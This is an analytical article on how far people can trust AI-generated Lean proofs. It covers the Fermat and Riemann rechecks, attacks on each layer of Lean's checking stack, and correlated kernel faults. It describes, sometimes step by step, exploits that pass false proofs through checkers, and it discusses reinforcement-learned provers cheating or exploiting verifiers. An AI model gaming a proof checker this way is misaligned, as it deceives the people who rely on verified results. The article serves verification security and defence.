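In May 2025 GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's `apply?` proof to two general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and asked them to check it without using Lean. Both noticed that the `apply?` line proved nothing. But both also rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors, because they couldn't follow its tactics. Another Lean user, Thomas Zhu, pointed out that o3 had invented some errors in the first proof and that Opus 4 had missed some real ones. Two proofs are a tiny sample, but a checker that rejects valid proofs isn't much help in finding a rare fake.

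In September 2026 two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, made a public bet of $256 on a harder version of this question. Max wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- The proof attracts discussion among Lean users, for example because it claims an important result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time on it.
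- Even so, at least 48 hours go by before anyone discovers that the proof is flawed. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of any bug or vulnerability in Lean, broadly understood.

The loser pays a charity the winner chooses. Both agree that such an event would be a sign of serious misalignment in the model that wrote the proof, and that Lean would urgently need hardening.

Max has about eight years' experience of formal methods and a background in computer security. Max argues that AI companies are under great financial pressure to train models on tasks that a computer can grade, and that theorem proving is the best such task. Reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and Max sees no reason why Lean should be an exception. Max also learned from security work that attackers find routes nobody considered, such as Rowhammer, which changes data in memory by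 repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. Max expects some exploits to be hidden too well for a quick expert review to find.

Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative, agrees with much of this. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but thinks Lean users would catch a fake proof quickly. An exploit has to survive whatever test they think of, and Lean makes it easy to write new tests. For example, when someone writes the malformed type from Kumar's Collatz "disproof" back out as ordinary source code, the front end rejects it before it reaches the kernel. A program could run that test on every definition in a proof. Code that interferes with the front end also has to call a few distinctive functions, which a text search can often find. Users can study a kernel exploit in the exported certificate without running any of the prover's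 code.

Thomas worries most about the length of proofs, because experts can audit a short proof well but would find it much harder to spot a small exploit in millions of lines. Automatic tests reduce this problem because computers can check long proofs without tiring, but the tests detect only exploits that leave the kind of trace they were designed to find. The equality-cache bug came from a sequence of individually correct answers, and it is hard to say in advance which test would have caught it.

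The two therefore disagree mainly about how fast people would find a flaw once they had a reason to look. If a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year, Thomas would win, so the bet doesn't measure the worst case. It runs until September 2027, and no proof appears to have met its terms by early December 2026.

### Rechecking Fermat's Last Theorem

Between 7 and 17 August 2026, a team of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. People gave them a one-line statement of the goal and occasional remarks about priorities. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof had 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines.

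The agents worked on a platform that checked each theorem separately and assumed the statements its proof relied on. This is efficient, but it allows circular proofs. If the proof of A uses B and the proof of B uses A, each passes its own check because the other statement is assumed, yet neither statement has been proved. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, one agent told the team that the honest description was still "pending the independent re-check".

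The next morning the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform. The agents' plan for this recheck included a check for circular dependencies among the theorems. A day later the team built everything as a single Lean project, set to fail if the final theorem used any `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. The build also derived Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the agents' version, so an odd intermediate definition could not have weakened the result. Comparator then replayed the proof through Lean's kernel, and nanoda, slightly modified for speed, accepted every declaration.

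Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate project to formalize the same theorem, checked for cheating. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard compiled the code and asked an AI agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines, which defined a convenience tactic. This filter would miss a metaprogram inside a proof, but comparator's replay covers that case. Buzzard considers it extremely unlikely that an exploit completed the proof.

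During the run, the agents repeatedly faced statements that only an exploit could have proved, because they wrote their own intermediate statements and several were false. One reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about. In the episodes that Anthropic published, the agents corrected false statements or changed their plans. Claude chose most of those excerpts, though, so they can't establish that no agent tried anything else.

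The proof was originally in Lean 4.30, whose kernel had bugs that the developers fixed that summer. Moving it to version 4.33 was a useful test because a proof that relied on one of those bugs would have stopped working. But the move changed 7,620 files, and 5,672 of them needed individual repairs, mostly or entirely for reasons unrelated to soundness, so a file that breaks after an upgrade is weak evidence of cheating. An agent that repairs thousands of files could also replace one exploit with another, so the new version needs the full set of checks again.

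### Rechecking the Riemann Hypothesis

On 12 November 2026, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be verified in Lean. According to Xataka, the questions are whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

The statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib as a single line, which Alpöge did not write. Dozens of people compiled the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched every byte of the original proof file, which is more than 61.5 billion bytes long. Lean's own kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all accepted every module, according to iXBT's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm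 Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) names two more checkers, con-leche and con-ron, which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

These checks protect against different failures:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding on other machines | Altered files, a hardware error on one computer | An exploit that works everywhere |
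| Listing the axioms | Placeholders and added assumptions | A kernel bug that gives `False` without an extra axiom |
| Comparing the statement with Mathlib's | A proof of a different theorem | A wrong definition in Mathlib |
| Replaying an exported certificate | Metaprograms that tamper with the original check | A fault in the kernel's handling of a rule |
| Running another kernel | A fault that only one kernel has | A fault that both have |

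A proof that exploited a kernel bug would also rebuild to matching bytes, so the match doesn't rule out such an exploit. Against a false proof that attacks the kernel, only the last row and any repairs developers later make to the kernel help.

A day after the Lean and Mathlib communities endorsed the proof, two further checks with Lean's official kernel were still running, including a replay of the complete export. The unfinished checks matter little, because the same kernel had already accepted each module separately and other kernels had accepted the whole export. Andrew Sutherland, who logged the checks, put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero".

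The rechecks matter far more for Riemann than for Fermat. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was correct, and the Lean version follows that argument. The Riemann Hypothesis had no earlier accepted proof to compare with. The mathematician Daniel Litt called the new proof very likely correct but said that no human understands it yet. Human understanding would be a check that shares no code with any kernel.

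None of the software can check whether a formal statement matches the question people care about. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura says that members of the Lean community ran OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof through checkers they had built themselves, and the proof passed. The article also reports that mathematicians were still arguing about whether the proof addresses the original problem.

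Famous theorems also get unusual attention. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, 162 of them with Lean proofs, and few of those proofs will have someone like Buzzard or Sutherland looking for exploits. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) argues that the volume of such proofs guarantees that most flaws will go undetected, and that one false result in a shared library could then support any number of others. The first claim is too strong for Lean proofs, because every check in the table except judging the definitions can run automatically, and a computer can check 162 proofs as reliably as one. But the volume does strain the limited time of people who can read a definition closely, or who know a subject well enough to doubt a theorem that every kernel has accepted.

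## What an attack costs at each layer

In training, provers have exploited whatever was easiest to reach, such as the `apply?` fault in Lean's front end. An adversarial prover would presumably do the same, so a strong kernel helps only if the software around it is also strong. If there are n separate routes to an accepted false proof, and route i costs cᵢ, then the cheapest attack costs

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

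Suppose breaking a kernel takes 1,000 hours of computing and escaping from the sandbox around it takes 300. Making the kernel ten times harder to break still leaves the easiest attack at 300 hours.

If the recipient exports the certificate and checks it in a fresh process, any exploit that depends on the original session fails, however easy it was to find.

### Code that runs beside the kernel

The easiest attack on Lean bypasses the kernel. Lean keeps a record of the theorems it has accepted, and a metaprogram can write to that record directly. In *PSA about trusting Lean proofs*, Limperg (2023) published about 15 lines of code that add a theorem stating `False`. Lean treats everything in the record as already checked by the kernel, so later proofs can use the fake theorem. Kevin Buzzard replied that Lean listed no axioms for such a proof.

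Mario Carneiro had known about this for some time and called it somewhat inherent in Lean 4's design. Lean 3 kept the record in a C++ object that users could change only through a fixed set of operations, but in Lean 4 it is an ordinary data structure that any program can build. Joachim Breitner added that untrusted code with full access to the computer could even replace the kernel with a tampered one, so protection inside the same process seems impossible. Within a day of Limperg's post, a Lean contributor had a prototype that ran every recorded theorem through the kernel again and rejected the fake one. Lean's lean4checker tool now does this.

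Replaying a proof does not help if the theorem is valid but means something other than what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example that redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication and then proves "1 + 0 = 0". The kernel correctly accepts this proof, and Lean displays the statement exactly as a reader would expect. Only a comparison with a trusted version of the statement reveals the changed meaning.

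These attacks require a basic knowledge of Lean, a few minutes, and a recipient who runs the file and believes the result. Such recipients are common because stronger checks are slow. Axiom Math's *verify proof*, a fast checking service, relies on Lean's record being accurate. According to its documentation, which refers users with untrusted code to slower tools, a creative adversary could fool the service with metaprograms. In Rute's thread, Chris Bailey argued that a full replay suits high-profile results but not an AI training loop. Training is therefore likely to use weaker checks.

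### Compiled evaluation

Suppose someone wants to prove that 1,000,003 is prime and has a program that tests for primes. With the tactic `decide`, the kernel works through the program's definition step by step until it gets "true". With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the program to machine code, runs it, and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. This can be far faster, but the proof is wrong if the compiled code gives a different answer from the definition.

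In the summer of 2026, the security company Trail of Bits found such a disagreement in a function that extracts a slice of a string, while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The kernel could therefore prove that the slice was empty, while `native_decide` "proved" that it contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". The company derived Fermat's Last Theorem from that contradiction, and Lean's editor showed its usual check marks. The flaw affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and made the definition and the compiled code agree within five days.

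An attacker may not need a bug. Lean lets a programmer tell the compiler to replace one function with another, usually for speed. In a January 2026 thread, James Hanson used this to declare a value that is true by definition but false when compiled, and then proved `False` in a few lines. Some checking services ban this instruction in submissions. The string flaw was more serious for those services because it was in Lean's own library, where the ban has no effect. Niels Voss wrote in Rute's thread that Lean has hundreds of these replacements and that they are very unlikely to all be correct.

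The simple defence is to accept only proofs that rely on the three standard axioms, since any proof that uses `native_decide` lists at least one other axiom. Older versions of Lean listed one general axiom for trusting the compiler. Since version 4.29.0, according to The Lean Language Reference, each computation has had its own axiom, so a reader can see exactly which results the proof takes on trust.

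### Checkers that read compiled files

GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify to check AI-generated proofs, before Lean had an official tool for this. It takes two compiled files, one with the trusted statement and one with the submission. It replays the submission through the kernel, then checks that the theorem is present, matches the trusted statement and uses no extra axioms. These checks stop Limperg's fake theorem and Rute's redefined addition.

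A compiled Lean file is close to a copy of the objects in the computer's memory, and Lean loads it without checking that the objects are well formed. Hanson (2026) exploited this in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* by putting a negative integer where Lean expected a natural number. The kernel's fast arithmetic mishandled the number, evaluating it as neither at most a certain bound nor greater than it. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and both SafeVerify and lean4checker accepted the result.

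The proof failed in Comparator because Comparator exports a proof as text before checking it. The export turned the malformed object into an ordinary number.

GasStationManager fixed SafeVerify within six hours. The tool was already supposed to reject definitions marked "unsafe", but it checked for them after the replay had dropped them, so the fix moved the check earlier. This blocks Hanson's example but does not change the format. Henrik Böving, who wrote comparator, called the number a red herring and expected that a crafted file could do the same with pointers to the wrong parts of memory. Lean's kernel assumes that ordinary Lean code built every object it receives, and no kernel can guard every pointer it follows. SafeVerify's Reservoir page also warns that the tool does not protect against code that attacks the computer during compilation.

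Other proof assistants may have the same problem. In *Surveying kernel vulnerabilities via non-proof term ways*, Hu asked users of Rocq, Agda and Idris whether their systems let a program get past the type checker. Böving suspected that someone could trick Rocq's kernel by tampering with its objects, but did not test this.

### How comparator reduces a proof to data

Comparator treats both the source file and the compiled file as hostile. *Comparator*'s documentation describes the procedure:

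1. The recipient writes a challenge file containing the trusted statement with its proof left out, and lists the theorems to check and the axioms to allow. The prover supplies a solution file.
2. Comparator builds the challenge in a sandbox and exports it as text. The sandbox, a program called landrun, uses access controls built into Linux. The build can read the disk but can write only to the project's build folder and the system's device files.
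3. Comparator builds and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares every definition behind the statement in the two exports, including the basic ones that the kernel treats specially. Rute's redefined addition fails here.
5. It compares the axioms behind the proof with the permitted list, which stops `native_decide`.
6. It sends everything in the solution's export through Lean's kernel and, if the recipient wishes, through nanoda. Limperg's fake theorem fails here.

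The prover's code runs only in step 3. After that, the prover can affect the verdict only through the text. Because comparator rebuilds every object from that text using ordinary Lean code, no forged pointer or negative "natural number" can remain.

The sandbox and the surrounding scripts still have to work. lean-eval, a benchmark that uses comparator to judge submissions, documents several tests of them. In one attack its developers considered, a submission starts a background program that keeps running after the build and replaces the compiled file just before the export. The developers tried this on 4 May 2026 and found that the sandbox blocked the submission from starting a shell or any of the other programs it needed. They warn that the attack could become possible again if a later version permits more programs.

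An attack can also exploit weaknesses unrelated to logic. In April 2026, a change to the developers' own scripts broke the rule that the preparation step must never build anything a submitter controls, and they reversed it in May. Landrun also runs without any protection, and gives no warning, on a Linux system that lacks the necessary access controls. Lean-eval therefore has a test submission try to write to five places before each evaluation and confirms that it can write only to the permitted one.

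Some challenges can be cheated without any technical attack. Suppose a challenge asks whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true. It leaves a proposition P blank and requires a proof that the hypothesis holds if and only if P does. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but a prover can set P to the Riemann Hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. Comparator would accept this proof, and its documentation says that a further check, perhaps by a person, is always necessary when a challenge leaves definitions blank.

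Comparator protects only the people who use it. In *Does anyone use Comparator?*, Rute (2025) asked Lean users that question in December 2025. Boris Alexeev, who had worked on many AI proofs of problems posed by Paul Erdős, was using a script he called "definitely easily exploitable". The team behind the prover Seed-Prover had relied on a cruder check of warnings, axioms and statements. Use has since grown. *Lean 4 Gradescope Autograder*, a tool for marking students' work, now uses comparator to confirm its verdicts, and Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, reports that Anthropic's August 2026 formalizations passed comparator's checks.

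### The runtime and its libraries

Even plain text has to pass through the software the kernel runs on. Lean's runtime manages memory by counting the references to each object and freeing the object when the count reaches zero. The count has 32 bits, so with enough references it wrapped around, and the runtime could then free memory that the kernel was still using. According to the Lean Language Reference's notes on version 4.33.1, an attacker could turn this into a proof of `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. That figure probably comes from the memory needed to overflow the count. If the count is signed, it overflows at about 2.1 billion references, which take up 17 GB at eight bytes each.

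Many desktop computers have that much memory, and a recipient who checks very large proofs may need more anyway. When a count reaches its limit, the runtime now freezes it and never frees the object. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so it never had the fault.

This fault also weakens an argument for comparator's design. Comparator runs Lean's kernel inside its own process, outside the sandbox. According to its documentation, this should be safe because the worst an exploit could do at that stage is make the kernel accept a bad proof, which it could also do if the kernel ran in a separate process. But memory errors of this kind sometimes let attackers run their own code, which here would run outside the sandbox. Nobody has published such an attack on comparator.

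Another weak point was GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases used version 6.1.2. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or later. The kernel also rejects numbers larger than 128 MB, or over 300 million digits, partly to keep its arithmetic in the range where GMP is used often. The Lean Language Reference's notes on version 4.34.0 do not describe a false proof based on the GMP bugs, so the work an exploit would take is hard to estimate.

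*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives the clearest figures for the effort needed to attack any layer. Its author had Claude test lean-zip, a compression library that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. Claude mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers made 105.8 million runs. They found no memory errors in the library's own code but found one in Lean's runtime. If a program requested a buffer of nearly the largest possible size, the runtime's size calculation overflowed, and it reserved about 23 bytes for a far larger amount of data.

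Sixteen fuzzers ran for 19 hours, or about 300 fuzzer-hours. If each used one processor core at a few cents an hour, the computing cost well under $50, excluding the cost of running Claude. The fuzzing found a memory error, not a false proof. The error affects functions that read files and random data, and an attacker can use a certificate to call them with a chosen size only if the checker makes the call. A metaprogram could call them directly, but an attacker who can run one has easier ways to cheat.

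### The kernel's own logic

A fault in how the kernel handles the rules is the most valuable to an attacker because it can survive export. The nested-type bug behind Kumar's Collatz "disproof" could survive it, although Hulin's bug of July 2026 could not.

The equality-cache bug shows how much skill such an exploit can take. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* preserves one exploit as a 290-kilobyte certificate. The kernel looked in the faulty cache only if the two expressions it was comparing had the same hash, a short number computed from an expression's contents. The attacker therefore had to choose padding that made the hashes match at two points in the kernel's work but not at a third. If either match failed, the kernel rejected the definition.

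In January, Böving was almost willing to bet that somebody could build an expression with a false hash stored inside it. Comparator would block this because it recomputes the hash from the text. In the equality-cache exploit, the hashes were genuine but collided, so any kernel with the same hash function and cache made the same mistake.

Once an exploit exists, reusing it takes almost no effort. In the advisory on the nested-type bug, Brossard rated the bug's severity 7.1 out of 10, partly because the exploit works every time and anyone can publish Lean code. The victim only has to build or check the project. Brossard's own exploit proved that 0 = 1, and Lean's replay tool accepted the proof.

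The effort it first took to find these bugs is much less clear. Kumar had help from an AI system, and OpenAI's internal models found the August bugs, but neither Kumar nor OpenAI has published how much computing it took. Stérin's search ran for 72 hours but found nothing in Lean. The fix for each known bug is public, but we can only guess how much work it would take to find another.

### Hardware

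Comparator's documentation lists the processor and memory among the things its sandbox relies on. There seems to be no published case of a proof assistant accepting a false theorem because of a deliberate hardware attack, so the cost of such an attack has to be inferred.

The attacker would have to change the right bit at the right moment. With a memory attack such as Rowhammer, that means controlling how the computer uses its memory and knowing roughly where the kernel keeps its data. A metaprogram might manage this during the build. A text certificate can influence memory only through what the kernel does with it, which is much harder to control. Comparator normally builds and checks a proof on the same machine, but a careful recipient could check the exported text on a second computer that has never run the prover's code.

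A design fault in a processor would be worse because it repeats on every chip of the same model. Intel's 1994 Pentium chips, for example, got certain divisions wrong. Checking the proof on a different kind of processor would probably reveal such a fault.

### The costs compared

| Layer | What the attacker needs | Effort to find an exploit | Does it survive export? | Basis for the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
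| Metaprogram beside the kernel | Basic Lean skills; a recipient who runs the file | Minutes, with about 15 lines of code | No | Inferred from the published code |
| Compiled evaluation | Compiled code that disagrees with its definition; a recipient who ignores the extra axiom | Minutes with a deliberate mismatch; one AI-assisted review for the string flaw | Not if the recipient checks axioms | Inferred |
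| Compiled files | Knowledge of how Lean stores objects; a checker that loads the file | Probably hours or days for an expert | Hanson's case did not | Inferred |
| Sandbox and scripts | A configuration mistake or a way out of the sandbox | Unknown | Does not apply, as the attack is on the checking process | Inferred |
| Runtime: buffer overflow | A program that requests an enormous buffer | 105.8 million runs over 19 hours | No false proof known | Measured for the bug only |
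| Runtime: reference count | 18 GB of free memory | Unpublished | Probably, if the checker uses Lean's runtime | Memory published, search effort inferred |
| GMP | An old version and a rare calculation | Unknown | Possibly, if the checker uses the same version | Inferred |
| Kernel logic | Detailed knowledge of the kernel, sometimes matching hashes | Unpublished | Yes, for several known bugs | Inferred |
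| Hardware | A way to disturb the recipient's machine | Unknown, probably high | Not on different hardware | Inferred |

If the recipient runs the prover's file in Lean and looks for check marks, C takes a few minutes. Replacing Lean's kernel with one a tenth the size would not change that.

Kernel size starts to matter once the recipient uses comparator. In the summer of 2026, the kernel's own logic was probably the easiest remaining layer to attack, since at least two kernel bugs got past comparator and lean-eval's developers failed to break the sandbox in the way they tried. This comparison is rough, because far more people were attacking the kernel than the sandbox. A smaller kernel would have removed some of those bugs, but the easiest target would then probably have been the runtime, the sandbox or the wording of the challenge. Shrinking the kernel therefore raises C only up to the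 effort needed to break the next weakest layer.

A simpler kernel can strengthen the layer beneath it too. A kernel without built-in arithmetic on large numbers doesn't need GMP, and it would have no fast arithmetic that could mishandle Hanson's malformed number. But it would also calculate slowly, and users who find it too slow may turn to compiled evaluation with `native_decide`. That takes an attacker much less effort to exploit, so a small kernel could lower C.

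### How AI changes the costs

AI makes little difference to metaprogram attacks, which already took almost no effort. It matters more for attacks on compiled evaluation, because comparing hundreds of replacement functions with their definitions is tedious work that people can easily hand to a model. Trail of Bits found its flaw without trying to attack Lean.

The change is larger for attacks on memory. In December 2025 Rute considered attacks that tamper with the challenge file beyond current AI and almost all Lean users. In January 2026 Böving thought nobody had built a pointer-based exploit because too few people in the Lean community had the skill and motivation, and pointed to how far attackers of web browsers go. Both judgements are now out of date, because by August OpenAI's models had found the reference-count fault, which is the kind of work Böving had in mind.

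Attacking kernel logic used to take a lot of work because someone had to understand several parts of the code at once and then work out an exact construction. Models can now do both, as OpenAI's agent did with the equality-cache bug. This has probably reduced the effort of finding a bug more than the effort of fixing one, since Lean's developers still have to understand the fault and review the repair. They often do so within hours.

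AI probably helps least with attacks on hardware, where an attacker still needs some way to disturb a particular machine. Its effect on attacks against the sandbox is harder to judge. Landrun relies on Linux, and a model good at finding operating system faults could escape the sandbox without any skill in logic.

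## Do independent kernels fail together?

A recipient who doesn't trust one kernel can run several and accept a proof only if they all do. Leonardo de Moura relied partly on this when he defended Lean in March 2026, since an attacker would have to defeat every kernel at once. Hindustan Times gave a similar reason to believe the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

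Extra kernels protect a recipient because a certificate has to get past every one of them. Extra layers do not protect in this way, since an attacker can choose whichever layer is easiest to break. A common-mode fault, which several kernels share, removes most of the protection from extra kernels because one exploit then defeats them all.

### How a shared fault changes the odds

Suppose a recipient runs three kernels, and each has a 5% chance of failing, meaning it contains a fault the prover can exploit. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.05³, or 0.0125%. Now suppose that 2 of those 5 percentage points come from a fault common to all three. They then fail together at least 2% of the time, or at least 160 times as often.

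Adding more kernels hardly helps. Let s be the probability of the shared fault, and let q be the chance that a kernel fails when there is no shared fault. The probability that all n kernels fail is

s + (1 − s)qⁿ.

With s = 2% and a total risk of 5% per kernel, q is about 3.1%:

| Kernels | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a 2% shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% |
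| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 2.000% |

With the shared fault, adding a second kernel cuts the risk by more than half, and all later kernels together lower it by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The figures for independent kernels are too high in one respect. They count every case in which all the kernels have faults, but an attacker needs a single certificate that exploits a fault in each one. A kernel rejects a certificate if any part of it breaks a rule. With two kernels, an attacker therefore can't combine a separate exploit for each, because each kernel would normally reject the part meant for the other. The same malformed piece has to pass both, and whether such a piece exists depends on the two faults.

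### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Long before anyone compared Lean kernels, engineers assumed that separately written programs fail independently. They used this assumption to justify running several versions of a safety-critical program and taking a vote among the outputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the classic test of the assumption.

Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked independently, using the same written specification, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

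Most versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the failures had been independent, about 130 of the million inputs would have made two or more versions fail. The actual number was 1,255, and eight versions failed together on two of those inputs. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson traced some of these joint failures to programmers who had made the same mistake. In other cases the mistakes were different but affected the same inputs, because some inputs were harder to handle.

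The experiment is an imperfect guide to proof kernels. It counted every wrong output as a failure, but a kernel that crashes or rejects a valid proof doesn't help an attacker. On the other hand, it used random inputs, and about one in 800 made two or more versions fail. An attacker who can choose the input needs to find only one such input.

### How separate Lean's kernels are

In February 2026 Lean had three complete kernels: the official one in C++, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean. Bailey and Carneiro were less isolated than Knight and Leveson's students, because they could read the official kernel's code and had no full specification to follow instead.

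*Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an early case in which Nanoda accepted theorems whose statements were not propositions. Nobody can prove `False` that way, but Joachim Breitner counted it as an error because the official kernel rejects such theorems and there was little else to serve as a specification. Bailey added the check. Decisions like this make the kernels agree more often, but they also lead other kernels to copy the official kernel's behaviour in cases where nobody is sure what is correct.

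Lean4lean is closer still to the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation" because it derives directly from the C++ code and probably shares some of its bugs. It is also a Lean program and runs on the same runtime as the official kernel, so the reference-count fault of August 2026 could affect both. A shared library carries a similar risk. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), older versions of GMP can cause wrong results, which kernels that don't depend on GMP will catch.

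All three kernels also depend on the same export tool. If the tool omits or alters part of a certificate, each kernel checks the wrong text. Each kernel then has to parse the certificate. One participant in the discussion with Breitner noted that a parser arguably belongs in the trusted base because it could change what a theorem means. And since all the kernels implement the same logic, a contradiction in that logic would pass every one of them, even if each were implemented correctly.

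### Faults that only one kernel had

In 2022 nanoda caught a bug in the official kernel's arithmetic. A second kernel is well suited to catching this kind of mistake. A sum has only one right answer, and a programmer who writes the arithmetic code from scratch or uses another library is unlikely to get the same wrong one.

Nanoda has had faults of its own. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes two false proofs that nanoda accepted until Bailey fixed it. One exploited nanoda's check of the rules for recursion on the natural numbers. Nanoda should have compared the certificate's rules with rules it had worked out itself, but it compared the certificate's rules with themselves, so any rules would pass. The exploit supplied a rule under which every recursive function returns its value at zero. Calculations with specific numbers still came out right because they used nanoda's built-in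 arithmetic, but calculations with variables used the false rule. The exploit used the contradiction between the two results to prove `False`.

The other false proof exploited a mistake in how nanoda compared universe levels, which made it treat level 1 as no higher than level 0. A recipient who also ran a kernel without these faults would have caught both proofs.

### The Collatz "disproof"

Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture is the best-known case in which one certificate got past two kernels. The main events took about two weeks:

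| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 21 July | Jeremy Chen reports a missing check in nanoda, and Bailey fixes it |
| 25 July | Kumar publishes the "disproof" |
| 28 July | Kiran Gopinathan reduces it to a small proof of `False` and reports a missing check in the official kernel; de Moura submits a fix within an hour |
| 28 July | Date on the release notes for Lean 4.32.2, which contains the fix |
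| 2 August | Jonathan Brossard publishes a security advisory |

Brossard wrote on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix, which conflicts with the date on the official notes.

The two kernels had different faults. The official kernel never type-checked certain arguments in nested types. Nanoda did check them, but it mishandled projections, which are expressions that read a field from a data structure. A projection in a certificate gives the name of a structure type, the number of a field, and a value to read the field from, and nanoda did not verify the type name. Kumar's proof put a projection with the wrong type name in one of the arguments that the official kernel skipped. The old nanoda checked that argument and accepted it.

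These faults were unusually easy to combine. An attacker can fill an unchecked argument with whatever malformed term the other kernel accepts. The Lean Language Reference warned that the same trick could work with unrelated bugs in other external checkers. Many other faults accept only one kind of malformed input, so fooling two kernels at once would require the second to have a fault that accepts the same kind.

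Brossard concluded from nanoda's acceptance that an independent recheck was not sufficient against this flaw. De Moura disagreed in his postmortem, which skybrian quotes, arguing that checking with an independent kernel still works because the attack needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions of both kernels. De Moura is right about the proof as Kumar published it, because nanoda's latest version already rejected it on 25 July, though a week-old copy would have given no protection.

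Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because Carneiro had ported its code for inductive types. Before Chen's report, a single invalid certificate could probably have passed the latest versions of all three kernels, though there is no sign that anyone built one in time.

The three explanations for the timing have different implications for a recipient. If Kumar was right that it was a coincidence, two compatible faults rarely come to light together, and this case is little help in predicting the next one. If Kumar's AI model had seen the nanoda report, then a public bug report for one kernel can supply half of an attack on people who haven't updated. If Breitner was right that stronger models were the cause, provers may soon find faults in several kernels at once. Hulin's AI-assisted discovery brings the total to three kernel bugs in about a week, which fits Breitner's explanation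 but doesn't rule out the others.

De Moura's fix makes the official kernel type-check the neglected arguments. While the developers were reviewing the fix, Arthur Adjedj raised a related case it did not cover, in which a type contains a hidden use of itself with the wrong parameter. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"* explains that nobody knows how to prove `False` from this example, so it is unsettled whether kernels should reject it. The official kernel has rejected it since August, but nanoda and lean4lean still accepted it in late November.

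### A bug in two kernels

The `is_prop` bug, #14807, is stronger evidence against independence because nanoda accepted the false proof without an unrelated fault in a different check. The bug concerns proof irrelevance, Lean's rule that any two proofs of the same proposition are equal.

Proof irrelevance is safe only if nobody can read data out of a proof. Suppose each proof of a proposition contains a value, either `true` or `false`. Proof irrelevance makes a proof containing `true` equal to a proof containing `false`. If the kernel lets someone read the values out, then `true` equals `false`, and anyone can prove `False`.

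Before the official kernel allows a read of a structure's field, it uses a routine called `is_prop` to check whether the structure is a proposition. The routine computed the type of the structure's type and checked whether the result was `Prop`, Lean's type of all propositions. Sometimes this computation got stuck, and the routine returned "not a proposition" when it should have reported an error, so the kernel allowed the read.

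Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"* describes how an exploit can reach that situation:

1. Choose two propositions, P and Q, that the kernel treats as equal even though their proofs behave differently in calculations.
2. Define a structure that contains a `true` or `false` value and whose type depends on a proof of P. For any unspecified proof of P, the calculation finishes and gives `Prop`, so the kernel accepts the structure as a proposition.
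3. Replace the proof of P with a particular proof of Q. The kernel allows this because it treats P and Q as equal, but now the calculation gets stuck.
4. Read the value out. `is_prop` no longer recognizes the structure as a proposition, while proof irrelevance still applies to it.

According to Lean's release notes, nanoda also accepted a false proof based on this bug, and the developers believe lean4lean does not have the bug. Bailey may have followed the official kernel's approach, or both kernels' programmers may have overlooked the same difficult case. Knight and Leveson found both kinds of joint failure.

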